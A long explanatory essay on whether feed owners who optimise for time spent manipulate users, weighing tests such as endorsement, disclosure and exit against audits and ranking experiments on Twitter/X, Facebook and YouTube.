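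The argument shows that someone is answerable for what a feed does. It doesn't show that anyone *intended* it, because a person can deliberately choose an objective without intending everything that follows from pursuing it. Hilbert allows for this by grading responsibility according to how specific each person's intention was and what he knew or should have known. He borrows the grades from the Model Penal Code, an influential template for American criminal law. Applied to the owner, they look roughly like this:

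| Grade | What it would mean for the owner |
|---|---|
| Negligence | He doesn't realise that his ranking may keep people watching against their judgement, but he should |
| Recklessness | He knows there is a serious risk that it does, and carries on without a good enough reason |
| Knowledge | He is practically certain that it does |
| Purpose | He chooses the ranking in order to keep them watching against their judgement |

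### What the owner's own research changes

Imagine the owner believes in March that time spent measures value. In April his researchers report that a third of users regret most of the time they spend on the app after 11 p.m. In May he reviews the metric and keeps it.

On Klenk's view, what happened in April doesn't change whether the owner manipulates people, because he was already indifferent in March. It does make him more blameworthy. On accounts that require the manipulator to ignore people's reasons deliberately, it may matter a great deal, because by May he can no longer say that he misread his users, at least about the hours after eleven.

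How far he moves up the table depends on what the report found. From a survey of regret, he would learn that something is wrong, and so know of a risk, but not whether a different ranking would help. If he had compared two rankings and found that the one he uses causes more regret, he would be close to certain. The internal documents that have come out in court mostly show that staff knew many users struggled to control their use, which is closer to the survey finding than to the comparison.

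An owner can be certain that his metric leads to regretted hours and still not intend them. One owner might keep the metric because most users benefit from it and he has nothing better, and he would be glad if the regretted hours disappeared. Another might keep it because the regretted hours make money. Hilbert quotes the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, who thought it nonsense to pretend that you don't intend the means you take to your end. If the second owner makes money through the woman's difficulty in stopping, he intends that difficulty, whatever he tells himself. For the first owner it is a side effect, though he may still have to answer for it.

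The two owners would react differently to a chance to remove the regretted hours. Suppose an engineer tests a prompt that asks people after twenty minutes whether they want to go on. Most do. A few leave, and nearly all of them say the next day that they were glad to. Time spent falls by 4 per cent. The first owner would probably launch the prompt. If the second rejects it because of the 4 per cent, he is protecting minutes that people gave up when asked, and it is hard to believe that those minutes were a side effect. He would have a better excuse if the prompt had badly annoyed everyone who stayed.

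### Exploitation or negligence

An owner who knows that users have trouble stopping can no longer claim to have misread their behaviour, but this knowledge alone doesn't make the owner's conduct exploitation. To exploit someone is to take unfair advantage of her, in this case by profiting from her trouble in stopping. An owner who knows about the trouble but would rather it went away isn't exploiting users, though the owner may still be doing something quite bad.

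Klenk suggests that exploiting a vulnerability plausibly involves harming someone, not just failing to benefit her. In the chips model, a user who judges her visits correctly never ends up worse off than if she had stayed away. By Klenk's test, an owner who maximised the time she spent would deny her a benefit but wouldn't exploit her. He could exploit only users who underestimate how hard it will be to stop.

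This seems too strict. The owner of the only boat in sight exploits a drowning man if he charges him his life savings for a rescue, even though the man is far better off than he would have been without the boat. The rescuer takes an unfair share of the gain. The time-maximiser in the chips model lengthens the session until the user gains nothing from her visit, so the charge of exploitation could apply even if she is no worse off than if she had stayed away.

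Negligence is easier to prove because it requires only that the owner failed to take the care he owed his users. It fits the owner in March if he had reason to suspect a problem and could have checked for one. By May he has read the report, so he knows the risk and negligence no longer fits. If he changes nothing and has no good reason for carrying on, "recklessness" describes him better. On present evidence, recklessness also seems a better charge than exploitation against the companies whose documents are public. Those documents show that a company knew of a problem much more often than they show why it kept a particular metric.

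The owner is usually a company, which makes it harder to say what the owner knows. The researchers who know about users' regret may never meet the engineers who set the weights, and the executives who approve the targets may have read neither group's reports. If a company knew something only when one employee knew it and had the power to act on it, a large company could avoid knowing almost anything. It seems fairer to say that a company knows what its staff have reported to the people whose job is to act on such reports.

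If blame increases with knowledge, companies also have a reason to stop doing research. An owner who never asks users whether they regret the time they spent avoids the knowledge that would make him more blameworthy. Treating his failure to find out as negligence partly solves this problem. And if he cancels a survey because he suspects it would show regret, he already knows about the risk, so he is reckless even without the results.

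## How to tell manipulation from catering to desire

Novelists and restaurant owners also make a living from other people's appetites, and few people accuse them of manipulation. A platform owner who says that he gives people what they want is claiming to be in the same line of work. Several philosophers and computer scientists have proposed ways to check such a claim, or have said things that suggest one. They yield five tests:

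1. The endorsement test: would the user, on reflection, endorse being moved in this way?
2. The disclosure test: would the influence still work if she knew how and why it worked?
3. The reasons test: did whoever chose the method have any regard for her reasons?
4. The conflict test: when time spent and her considered preferences conflict, which does the system follow?
5. The exit test: can she easily change the system or leave it?

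The endorsement test comes mainly from Ashton and Franklin, who argue that people have preferences about how their preferences change. One of the two dislikes mushrooms but wants to like them, so as not to miss out on the cooking. A feed of mushroom recipes that ended the dislike would be welcome, but a secret campaign by mushroom growers might not be, even if it had the same effect. Robert Goodin's 1980 book on political manipulation contains an older, related test. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Goodin asks whether an influence is deceptive and whether it goes against the "putative will" of the people subject to it, meaning what they presumably want. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum also rely on endorsement. According to *Autonomy and online manipulation*, they hold that an autonomous person reflectively endorses both her goals and her reasons for acting.

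The disclosure test draws on the hidden-influence view. Carroll and colleagues argue that if a person knows someone is influencing her and meaningfully assents, the influence is persuasion. The reasons test turns Klenk's indifference view into a question. In *Digital Well-Being and Manipulation Online*, Klenk (2020) applied his view to newsfeeds and concluded that their algorithms manipulate users, because their influence isn't intended to reveal users' reasons.

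The other two tests are inferences. The conflict test draws on the models of Kleinberg and of Anwar and colleagues, though neither group offers it as a test of manipulation. The exit test draws on two sources. *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?* (2023), a study of Amazon's book recommendations, measures "Barrier-to-Exit", which rises as a recommender system makes it harder for people to change their preferences. Sunstein writes about "sludge", obstacles that someone deliberately puts in people's way. Concluding that a system isn't manipulating people because they can easily leave it goes further than either source.

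### Four cases

In the first case, a novelist ends every chapter on a cliffhanger, and a reader finishes the book at two in the morning. In the second, a restaurant cooks with a lot of butter for diners who booked because of it. The third is the woman's video app, which is tuned to maximise time spent. The fourth is an app that asks her what she wants to see and for how long, and then follows her answers.

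*Compass* (2026) describes an existing short-video feed similar to the fourth app. While people scroll, it prompts them to write down what they want on reflection, and it occasionally reminds them of it. The feed keeps readjusting to those preferences, because people's viewing behaviour could otherwise gradually shift the recommendations away from what they wrote.

| Test | Gripping novel | Rich food | Feed tuned for time spent | Feed that asks and obeys |
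|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsement | Usually passes | Passes for willing diners | Depends on the viewer | Usually passes |
| Disclosure | Passes | Passes | Unclear | Passes |
| Reasons | Depends on why the cliffhangers are there | Mostly passes | Fails | Depends on why the owner asks |
| Conflict | Hardly arises | Passes | Fails | Passes if her answers match her considered preferences |
| Exit | Passes | Passes | Easy to close, harder to change | Passes |

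Readers buy thrillers to be gripped, and knowing how a cliffhanger works doesn't stop it from working. But the reasons test would count a novelist as manipulative if she put in cliffhangers only because they keep people turning pages, without regard for whether her readers had reason to read on. Carroll and colleagues report a similar problem with a definition of manipulation by AI systems, whose proposers admit that it might wrongly label a story that plays on the emotions as harmful. Suspense does seem to be a reason to read on, since readers came for it, but the owner of a feed could say the same about any clip that is fun to watch.

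The conflict test hardly applies to the novel, because a printed book can't detect that a reader has an early train. It does apply to the restaurant, which passes if the waiter takes the bread away when a diner asks. It would fail if he kept refilling her basket after she had asked him to stop, even though the bread would be the same and she could still leave. A restaurant or bar can also get people to consume more without showing them a reason to. Butter makes food taste better, which is a reason to eat it, but salting free nuts to sell more beer doesn't show anyone a reason to drink.

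The time-tuned feed fails the conflict test by definition, since its owner built it to follow time spent. It passes the disclosure test if the influence only has to survive the woman's knowledge of it, because she already knows that the app is trying to keep her there and stays anyway. Carroll and colleagues avoid this result by requiring assent as well as awareness, but the outcome then depends mostly on her assent, and the test becomes hard to distinguish from the endorsement test. The disclosure test also can't be run in full, because nobody can tell her why the app chose a particular clip.

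A woman who uses the app late at night can close it with one tap, whereas the subscriptions that designers call "roach motels" are very easy to start and much harder to cancel. But ease of leaving is a poor guide to whether someone will stay away. Jongepier and Klenk, who edited *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation*, admit that one of them deleted email from their phone and now keeps logging back in through the browser. Changing the feed is harder than closing it, because the woman has to retrain it through her own behaviour, including the late-night use that is the problem.

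Even a feed that shows users what they say they want can fail the reasons test. Suppose its owner asks users what they want only because those who are asked cancel less often. He resembles Klenk's politician, who offers voters sound arguments only because arguments win elections. On the indifference view, the owner may be manipulating his users even though he follows their instructions.

### Where the tests disagree

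Suppose a viewer is glad to spend her evenings on the time-tuned feed. The feed passes the endorsement test in her case because she endorses how it influences her, but it still fails the conflict test. The results differ because the endorsement test is about a particular influence on a particular person, while the conflict test is about what the system would do if her judgement changed. On the narrower version of premise 5, which concerns people whom an owner deliberately keeps watching against their judgement, the feed's owner hasn't manipulated this viewer, although he runs a feed that would keep her watching if she came to want her evenings back.

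The opposite disagreement between the tests is more awkward for critics. The best feed for Anwar and colleagues' student, who ought to be revising, shows her only its least tempting items, or nothing at all. Lee and Sundaram's "consumer" feed also bores people into leaving. Such a feed passes the conflict test, but if it goes dull at ten o'clock without notice, it steers people by a hidden method that shows them no reason to leave. A student who found out might simply scroll past the dull clips to look for better ones, so the influence might also stop working once disclosed.

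A recommender system can serve a user's considered preferences and still manipulate her. If she had asked to spend the evening studying, for example, the system's owner could avoid manipulating her by stopping the recommendations and displaying a message that reminds her of her request. She would then know what was happening and why, and could overrule it.

### What twelve seconds of watching might mean

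Both the endorsement test and the conflict test require evidence about considered preferences, and Brown thinks that feeds collect the wrong kind. His six explanations of why the man scrolled past one video and stopped at the next for twelve seconds call for quite different recommendations:

| Why he stopped | What he would like next |
|---|---|
| He generally enjoys videos of this kind | More of them |
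| It caught his eye, and on reflection he prefers neither kind | Either kind |
| It caught his eye, but he thinks such videos are a waste of time | The kind he scrolled past |
| It caught his eye, but he thinks both kinds are a waste of time | Some third kind |
| He wasn't watching, because his wife was talking to him | The twelve seconds are no guide |
| He watched it out of loathing | No more of them |

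Drawing conclusions from thousands of videos rather than one would average out the interruptions, because the man's wife doesn't time her remarks to coincide with a particular genre. It wouldn't correct for the videos that merely caught his eye. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* argues that clicks and views over-represent fast, emotional reactions. More data doesn't remove this bias, but gives the owner a more precise estimate of what catches the man's eye.

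Brown's claim that nobody can infer second-order desires from behaviour seems slightly too strong. If a man deletes an app every Sunday night, or sets himself a limit and keeps to it, his behaviour is quite good evidence of which desires he wants to act on. The claim is more plausible for clicks and watch time, which people produce without much thought. A system that can't detect second-order desires will still satisfy them some of the time, as it does for the glad viewer, but its owner can't tell from watch time when this is happening.

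### When a feed tells people something about themselves

Brown's larger subject is authenticity, or being one's real self. He describes two parts of it and says there may be others. The first, volitional alignment, means acting on desires one reflectively endorses. The second, self-understanding, means knowing what those desires are, or knowing oneself well enough to form good ones. His example is a lawyer who chose her career to please her parents and would rather be a painter. To live authentically, she would have to quit, but she would first have to understand why she is unhappy.

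He thinks feeds threaten the first part but can help with the second. The BBC journalist Ellie House realised that she was bisexual after Netflix recommended more and more series with lesbian storylines or bisexual characters, and Spotify suggested a playlist described as "sapphic". The philosopher Casey Doyle has warned against letting algorithms settle what is in one's own mind. Brown replies that the recommendations raised a question that House answered herself, rather than simply deferring to them.

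Recommendations can also mislead people about themselves. Brown imagines Farah, who considers herself a progressive Muslim but keeps seeing posts aimed at conservative Muslim women. She decides that she must be behaving like a conservative, and limits contact with her relatives to correct this. In fact, the system is mainly responding to where she lives. Brown therefore wants recommender systems to include an explanation of "users like you", so that someone like Farah can tell whether she was matched on her behaviour or her postcode.

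House's case is a problem for a feed that asks users what they want and shows them only that. She was unlikely to request a sapphic playlist before she knew she might want one, so such a feed might never have suggested it. Yet she would presumably endorse the suggestion now. An influence can therefore pass the endorsement test even if the user didn't ask for it, and a feed limited to requests may keep people from finding out what they want. Brown suggests that the system point out the pattern and ask whether the user would like more of the same. That way, the user can still discover new interests, but she decides whether to pursue them.

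### Why the reflective self should have the last word

A woman who planned to be asleep by 11.40 may still be awake then, laughing at a clip. She now knows how funny the clip is, which she didn't know when she made the plan, and it isn't obvious why the plan should take priority over what she wants now. Anwar and colleagues quote St Paul's complaint that "I do the very thing I hate", but the complaint alone doesn't show that the part of him that hates the act is more truly him than the part that does it.

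One reason to trust a user's earlier plan to stop watching over her choice at 11.40 p.m. is that she took more into account when she made the plan. Tomorrow's tiredness is hard to imagine while a clip is playing, whereas earlier she could consider both. This is a good reason to trust the plan about sleep, but a weaker one to trust it about pleasure, which people tend to undervalue when they plan a sensible evening.

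People's behaviour also supports the planner. Most people who could set limits in the 2020 screen-time experiment did so, and hardly anyone seems to want a tool that would stop their morning self from deleting an app. But the comparison isn't quite fair, because the planner acts first and the later self can object only by snoozing the limit, which she often does.

A critic of feeds may not need to settle which self has authority. Even if neither does and the woman is simply divided, that doesn't entitle a company that earns money from one side to decide the matter by choosing clips that strengthen that side. Similarly, if two business partners disagree about whether to sell their shop, the buyer isn't entitled to get one of them drunk, even if nobody can say which partner is right. This argument supports asking the woman whether she wants to go on, but not closing the app on her, since that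 would also decide the matter for her.

The result of reflection also depends on when it takes place. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) defines reflective endorsement as how far a person supports a whole course of events, judged by the preferences she has at the end. The paper acknowledges that the answer depends on which end point is chosen, and mentions alternatives such as requiring her approval over a longer period. A student who spends a year watching chess videos might regret it in the exam term and be glad of it at forty. The system may also influence the preferences she uses to judge. Ashton and Franklin point out that a recommender system could aim to change people's meta-preferences, and then change their preferences with their full approval. They don't know how easy this would be.

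### Whether people mean what they say they want

An owner who wants to follow users' considered preferences will usually have to ask about them, and the answers may be partly for show. The psychologist Tom Stafford, in *The Surprising Deceptions of Individual Choice*, calls his account of his taste in music "pretentious blathering" and contrasts it with the record of what he plays. Anwar and colleagues cite a study of Quickflix, a DVD rental service, which found a difference between the films customers added to their queues and the order in which they watched them. Someone who tells a video app that she wants documentaries may be saying so out of guilt, or because she would like others to see her as a person who watches them.

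*Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) warns that users may also misrepresent their views when asked, to get better recommendations. For example, a woman who mildly dislikes football might claim to hate it to get rid of the last few clips. The paper also notes that formal methods of finding out what people prefer, such as repeatedly making them choose between two options, take a lot of effort from users.

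A deeper difficulty is that users may have no preference until somebody asks. Brown cites the psychologist Paul Slovic, who argued in 1995 that people construct some preferences only at that point. If so, the wording of the question influences the answer. "How long would you like to relax tonight?" will probably get longer times than "How much of tonight are you willing to give up?" An owner who tried both and kept the one that produced longer times would be optimising his survey for time spent, as he used to do with his feed.

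Stated wishes still have value. A preference that someone forms when asked can still be hers, just as a resolution is hers even if a friend's question prompted it. The guilt behind a stated wish can also be justified. What people do after answering can help show whether they meant it. If a woman asks for documentaries, skips every one and changes her settings back within a week, she probably didn't mean it. If she skips most of them but keeps the setting for a year, it is harder to tell, and the platform's owner would do better to ask her again than to choose the interpretation that earns him more.

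He also doesn't need people's answers to be free of temptation. If temptation affects their answers less than their choices, as Anwar and colleagues assume of ratings, he can use stated wishes to correct what he infers from behaviour, without assuming that they show exactly what anyone wants.

### Overruling people for their own good

In comments on Vendrov and Nixon's *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah described how following users' reflective judgements could go wrong. People asked what they would like to have watched might reject all "unvirtuous fun", then stop using the service because no fun was left. Or the owner might collect judgements from an unrepresentative group and apply them to everyone, so people who wanted mindless fun could no longer get it. Shah thought most people either like these services or don't mind them.

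A woman who removes the fun from her own feed has made a mistake she can correct, but the platform's owner overrules her if he removes it because other people disapproved. Calling the result her considered preference makes it worse. The endorsement test and the conflict test have to refer to her own judgement, including her judgement that a silly hour after work is exactly what she wants.

The method matters even when it helps a user act on her own judgement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back. A friend manipulates her into keeping to her decision. He seems to be supporting her autonomy, and what he does is probably not wrong on balance, but it still seems that helping her without manipulation would have been better. The friend may not have had another way to help, but a platform owner usually does,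 because he can ask users what they want.

The paternalism objection is therefore strong against a feed that secretly steers people towards what its owner thinks is good for them, but much weaker against a limit that a user sets for herself and can lift, perhaps after a short wait. She may resent the limit when it takes effect, but she can hardly complain that somebody else is making her choices for her.

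Obeying users' meta-preferences raises a further problem, separate from manipulation. Carroll and colleagues point out that respecting some of them may be ethically unacceptable. A teenager with an eating disorder might sincerely ask for videos that strengthen her wish not to eat. A feed that complied could pass all five tests and still do her serious harm.

### The Netflix engineer's objection

An engineer who worked on Netflix's recommender system made a more basic objection in a comment on Vendrov and Nixon's essay. The essay asks why recommender systems aren't already aligned with what users value, and the engineer didn't know what that meant or how anyone would measure it. People certainly prefer Netflix's or YouTube's recommendations to random ones, the engineer wrote, and "in that basic sense, I think we are already aligned".

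Participants in the discussion that followed pointed out that only a small fraction of Netflix users rate anything, and that controls often fail because people don't use them. They added that if a service followed people's stated preferences and more of them cancelled, it would be unclear whether they really wanted not to subscribe or had described their tastes badly.

Another commenter doubted that people always prefer the recommendations to random ones. This commenter had tried to turn off YouTube's recommendations because they led to more viewing than he or she wanted. The experiment with random feeds in India showed that personalised feeds keep people on the platform longer, but the dispute is about whether people also like them more.

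The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long-Term User Value* (2025) treats the settings that users choose for themselves as the best evidence of what they want in the long term. Where no such settings exist, platform owners can survey users, or use the answers they have to predict how other users would respond. The institute accepts that only a fraction of users adopt controls and that surveys reach few people. As a check, it proposes outside surveys of how many users regret their time on a platform or report losing control of it. Such surveys need careful wording, because asking people whether a system changed their behaviour can itself incline them to say yes, as Carroll and colleagues warn in a related context.

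Carroll and colleagues suggest that Facebook could ask people how much time they want to spend on it next month. Suppose a group of users say 20 hours on average, but spend 35 under the present ranking and 24 under another. The second ranking shrinks the gap between the time they want to spend and the time they do spend from 15 hours to four, which is some evidence that it fits their wishes better. It isn't proof, because frequent crashes could also shrink the gap. Facebook would also have to check that people were getting what they came for, perhaps by asking whether they would like to switch back.

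Khosrowi and Beck (2026) argue in *Like It or Not* that research on recommender systems has no coherent account of how preference, choice and welfare are related, and that it relies on economic theories that later work has undermined. This supports the engineer's point that nobody had properly said what alignment would consist of. But an owner doesn't need a complete theory of welfare to discover that one ranking leads more people past their own limits than another. The lack of such a theory is a reason to be cautious about claims that a feed is aligned.

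### Which tests survive

The reasons test doesn't distinguish manipulation from catering to desire well. It can count against the novelist and the obedient feed as well as the feed that maximises time spent, so it is more useful for judging how much blame an owner deserves than for deciding whether he manipulates anyone.

The exit test is better at detecting manipulation than at ruling it out. An app's owner who hides the controls or makes it hard to leave probably expects that people would go if they could. But the fact that a user could always have closed the app is only weak evidence that it didn't manipulate her. The disclosure test is also inconclusive. It is a bad sign if people stop responding to an influence once they understand it, but a conjuring trick also stops working once the audience knows how it's done. Explaining why the trick is innocent requires an appeal to endorsement,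 since the audience came to be fooled and doesn't mind.

The endorsement and conflict tests hold up best against the objections, but they need to be used together. Under the conflict test alone, a feed that secretly bores people into going to bed would not count as manipulative. If only the endorsement test were used, no feed would count as manipulating a viewer who happens to be content with it, whatever it would do to her if she changed her mind. Both tests also need better evidence than watch time and should follow the user's own judgement, which she must be free to revise.

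The owner of a recommender system seems to cater to users' desires if he follows what users want on reflection, where he has evidence of it, by methods they would accept if he explained them. He seems to manipulate users if he has that evidence but puts time spent first anyway, by methods they would reject. If he has no such evidence, he may be misreading his users or neglecting to find out what they want.

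For the woman in bed, the answer then depends a good deal on what she has told the app. If she has never said she wants to stop, the owner can't distinguish her ninety minutes from those of someone who is glad to be watching. But if she has set a limit of ten o'clock, and each time she snoozes it the app shows her the clips that have best kept other people watching past their limits, he can't say that he is giving her what she wants.

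## What happens when ranking follows users' stated wishes

If a user sets a limit of ten o'clock and the app's owner keeps showing her clips after that, he presumably thinks that obeying her would cost him money, though he may be wrong. If ranking by what users say they want costs owners little over the years, the problem is largely mismeasurement, and better measurement would help both owners and users. Owners have a lasting reason to resist such ranking if it costs them a lot. The most direct evidence comes from experiments that change a ranking and from audits that compare what a ranking shows with what users say they want.

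### What Twitter users said about their feeds

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) reports an audit of Twitter (now X). In February 2023, 806 American users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown each of them, and covered the page so they couldn't read the tweets yet. The researchers also fetched the ten latest tweets from the accounts each person followed. They shuffled the two sets together and asked, for each tweet, whether the user wanted to see tweets like it. They scored a yes as 1, indifference as 0 and a no as −1.

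In a 2023 preprint by Milli, Carroll and colleagues, users wanted the engagement-ranked tweets only slightly more than the chronological ones, with averages of 0.53 and 0.51. For political tweets, they wanted the chronological ones more, with averages of 0.52 and 0.47. The political tweets that the engagement ranking picked were also much angrier than those in the chronological feed.

Twitter's internal experiments had found that people spent longer on the service with the engagement ranking than with a chronological feed. So the ranking increased use while hardly increasing how much people wanted each tweet. That fits the charge, but it doesn't prove premise 3, because the researchers asked people what they wanted to see, not how long they wanted to stay. The woman in bed might have said yes to each of her 45 clips and still have wished she were asleep. The extra time may also have been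 well spent, if reading more tweets was better than whatever else users would have done.

Milli and colleagues then simulated a third feed from the ten tweets, out of roughly twenty, that each user had most wanted to see. Its tweets were happier, less angry and less partisan than those in the engagement feed, but the drop in partisanship came almost entirely from including fewer tweets from the other side. The feed also contained fewer attacks on the user's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, they removed much of the hostility without showing users more tweets from their own side.

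People who want feeds to follow users' stated wishes and people who want feeds to be less partisan both object to ranking by engagement, but they want different things. A user who asks to see fewer posts from political opponents, and then does, can hardly complain of manipulation, but she learns less about what the other side thinks.

The simulation chose from only about twenty tweets per person, half of them picked by the engagement ranking. A platform has far more to choose from, perhaps including polite tweets from the other side that people would be glad to read. Nobody used the third feed, so the audit couldn't measure how long people would have stayed on it.

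### Replies to posts that people dislike

A later audit, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), suggests one reason why engagement and stated wishes diverge. In September and October 2024, the researchers asked 715 American X users about their basic values, such as tradition, caring and independence. They then used a language model to label the values expressed in posts from the accounts those users followed, and checked which of the posts X's ranking promoted.

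People followed accounts that broadly matched their values, with an average correlation of 0.30 (1 means that the two orderings of values agree perfectly, and −1 that they are opposite). The correlation between users' values and those the ranking promoted was −0.15. It was −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans, though in a second study it was slightly positive for Republicans. Users thought the ranking matched their values better than it did.

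Epstein and colleagues think that replies may be to blame. People mostly liked and reposted posts that fitted their values, but Democrats replied slightly more to posts that didn't. X's published code gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. So if a man replies to a post to call it a disgrace, the system may show him more posts of that kind, and he may reply to those too.

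If this is right, part of the problem is mismeasurement, and X could reduce it by giving replies less weight. But the data on what people did with posts came from only 149 participants, and Epstein and colleagues say the explanation still needs a causal test. It is also unclear what X would lose, since time users spend arguing with strangers is still time spent on X.

An owner could also ask people for their values and rank by the answers. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) describes a test in which 141 people compared two versions of their own Twitter feed, one ranked by a value they held and the other by engagement. A feed ranked by values would follow what a person cares about in general, which may be quite different from what she wants to watch after a long day.

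### What chronological feeds cost

The simplest alternative to an engagement ranking is to show posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first. During the 2020 US election, researchers switched consenting Facebook and Instagram users to feeds of this kind. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023) reports that these users spent substantially less time on both platforms. Over three months, their time fell by an average of 20 per cent on Facebook and 10 per cent on Instagram, according to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which records a workshop of 18 specialists, with seven large platforms represented.

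Two older company experiments had similar results. In 2018 Facebook found that a partly chronological feed had cut time spent by 3 per cent after ten days, and time spent was still falling when the test ended. Twitter kept some users on a chronological feed from 2016, and they saw about 38 per cent fewer tweets a day than other users.

These large losses came from switching to a chronological feed, which isn't the same as giving people what they want. Facebook's ordinary ranking penalises things like clickbait, and a chronological feed removes most of those penalties. In the 2020 experiment, people with chronological feeds saw 70 per cent more content from untrustworthy sources on Facebook and 20 per cent more on Instagram. They also saw more political content on both, though less uncivil content on Facebook. The results show that the platforms' ordinary ranking beats a rather poor alternative,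 which doesn't prove that it gives users what they want.

Newer evidence makes the loss of engagement look less certain. In the 2023 experiment on X by Gauthier and colleagues, people who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithm engaged more, but those who switched from the algorithm to the chronological feed showed no comparable change. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) simulated the switch to a chronological feed using records of who had retweeted whom. Users made 1.5 fewer retweets on average, but in about a third of the simulated months they made more. Retweets are a poor measure of time spent, though, since someone can scroll for an hour without retweeting.

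### Rankings that researchers designed

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge, which altered desktop feeds around the 2024 election, also measured how its five rankings affected time spent. On average, people spent 22 fewer seconds a day on Facebook and 12 fewer on Reddit, but 19 more on X. Stray and colleagues conclude that a platform can show people less divisive material without necessarily hurting its business. They also think the experiment ran long enough to capture lasting effects, because users usually adjust to a new ranking within about three months.

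Stafford, in *Another algorithm is possible*, quotes Stray as saying "we don't know why" X differed. Stafford speculates that X had made its users so angry that the new rankings were a relief. Alternatively, some people may have moved from X's phone app to its website, where the feed had become more pleasant. The extension measured only the website, so it would have recorded this as extra time.

The experiment is limited evidence about stated wishes, because researchers and a panel of judges chose the rankings. Users reported slightly worse experiences with them, by 0.038 standard deviations. Most of this decline came from two rankings, one that inserted news and one that replaced political posts with posts that challenged stereotypes about the parties. The ranking that promoted constructive posts and demoted outrage did not make users' experiences detectably worse. Owners lost little from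 the rankings, but some rankings were based on an idea of what was good for users that users didn't entirely share.

*Platforms Can Optimize for Metrics Beyond Engagement* (Stray and Hadfield, 2023) described an experiment that comes closer to the question, a collaboration with Meta employees that would change Facebook's ranking for volunteers and make it respond to their feedback over several months. The collaborators do not seem to have published any results, which is a pity because the most useful evidence in this dispute would come from a long trial on a real platform in which users' own feedback steers the feed.

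### Predicting what people would say

Platforms already use stated preferences to some extent. They can't ask everyone about every post, so they ask a few people about a few posts and predict the rest:

1. The platform shows a random sample of users a question about a particular post, such as whether it was worth their time.
2. Engineers train a model to predict the answer from facts about the post, the user and her past behaviour.
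3. The predicted answer becomes another term in the value model, with a weight of its own. It then affects everyone's ranking, including that of people who have never answered a survey.

Facebook has surveyed users about its feed since at least 2016, when it had more than a thousand people rate their experience every day (Zhang and Chen, *Using Qualitative Feedback to Show Relevant Stories*, 2016). By 2020 the company was also combining surveys with records of which posts people hid or reported, to predict what they would not want to see (Sethuraman, Vallmitjana and Levin, *Using Surveys to Make News Feed More Personal*, 2019). Five of the seven platforms at the 2024 workshop said they used predicted survey answers. Platform owners therefore know how to take account of stated preferences, and the important question is how much weight they give them.

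The predictions are often poor. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so the predictions account for only about 4 per cent of the variation. If the model relies heavily on past behaviour, it may also bring back the problem that the survey was meant to solve. For example, if watch time were the best predictor of whether people call a clip worthwhile, giving the predicted answer a large weight would mostly mean giving more weight to watch time.

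The wording of a survey question also affects the answers. "Worth your time" is a low bar, and workshop participants said it was hard to get answers below 4 on a five-point scale. Cunningham and colleagues add that a company can try wordings until it finds an innocuous question whose answers justify a ranking change it already wanted to make.

Several platforms reported that at least one of their survey models was associated with better long-term retention, although other models weren't, and Cunningham and colleagues know of no clear public evidence on whether this is so. Even if the reports are accurate, they may overstate how often following users' stated wishes improves retention, because companies can keep the survey questions that help retention and drop the rest. If a company tries ten questions and keeps three, the seven it drops may still have measured something users wanted.

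### How long an owner waits before he counts the cost

Platforms also use quality signals, which give a post the same score for every viewer, such as how likely it is to be spam or how informative paid raters would find it. These signals aren't stated preferences, but they often agree with them, because posts that score badly tend to be ones people hide or rate poorly in surveys.

They provide the best public evidence that the cost of an alternative can change over time:

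| Change | Early effect on use | Later effect on use |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube demotes "trashy" or tabloid-style videos | Watch time 0.5% lower after three weeks | Higher than in a comparison group after three months |
| Facebook removes many quality signals for a random group | About 0.4% more posts seen after one month | Less activity than other users after two years |

In both cases, the lower-quality ranking performed better at first but worse later. Perhaps people click on low-quality content for a while and then lose interest in the service. According to Cunningham and colleagues, tests to decide whether to launch a change typically run for only one or two weeks. A company that relied on those tests alone would probably have rejected YouTube's change and approved the removal of Facebook's signals, and both decisions would have been against its own interests. Companies can avoid this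 mistake by withholding changes from a comparison group for six to twelve months, as some do, although even that might have been too short in Facebook's case.

This supports the view that owners often misread their users. But some owners have known for years that people engage with things they don't like. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg wrote that people engage more with posts that come close to breaking the rules, "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content", so he can't claim to believe that engagement simply measures what people like.

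Quality signals also have limited relevance to the woman's evening. They depend on somebody else's judgement, and a clip that passes every quality test can still be hard to stop watching. All 45 of her clips might have been charming, original and free of clickbait.

### Controls that few people touch

Users can state their wishes most directly through controls, such as a button to see less of something or a setting that switches off the ranking, but few people use them. Most platforms at the workshop said that only a few per cent of users ever used any control other than following accounts. One had raised participation as much as tenfold, partly by making controls easier to find.

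Default settings matter more than the option to change them. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2021 Meta document, taken from a court case, about a setting that hid the number of likes on a post. When people had to turn the setting on, 0.72 per cent did, but 35 per cent kept it when it was on by default. Neither figure measures precisely what people wanted, because some users in each group presumably never thought about the setting. But an owner gives up almost nothing by offering a control that he knows hardly anyone will find, so the existence of a control is weak evidence that he wants to follow users' wishes.

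When people do use controls, the information is valuable. In 2022 Facebook trained a model on small signals of dislike, such as a tap on the X in the corner of a post, and used it in ranking. Users became 3.3 per cent more likely to call posts worth their time, and viral inflammatory content fell by 8 to 10 per cent. But some users game such signals by reporting posts they merely disagree with, to stop others from seeing them.

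Language models may make controls less tiresome, because users can describe what they want in ordinary words. *Bonsai* (2025) presents a tool that builds a social media feed from such a description. *PILOT* (2025) describes a similar system for Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders build feeds, and reports two studies of how people used it. Quick reactions helped people adjust their feeds while browsing, and written rules and plain descriptions suited more deliberate choices. People switched between these controls depending on what they were doing. They also needed to see what the system had recorded about them so that they could correct it.

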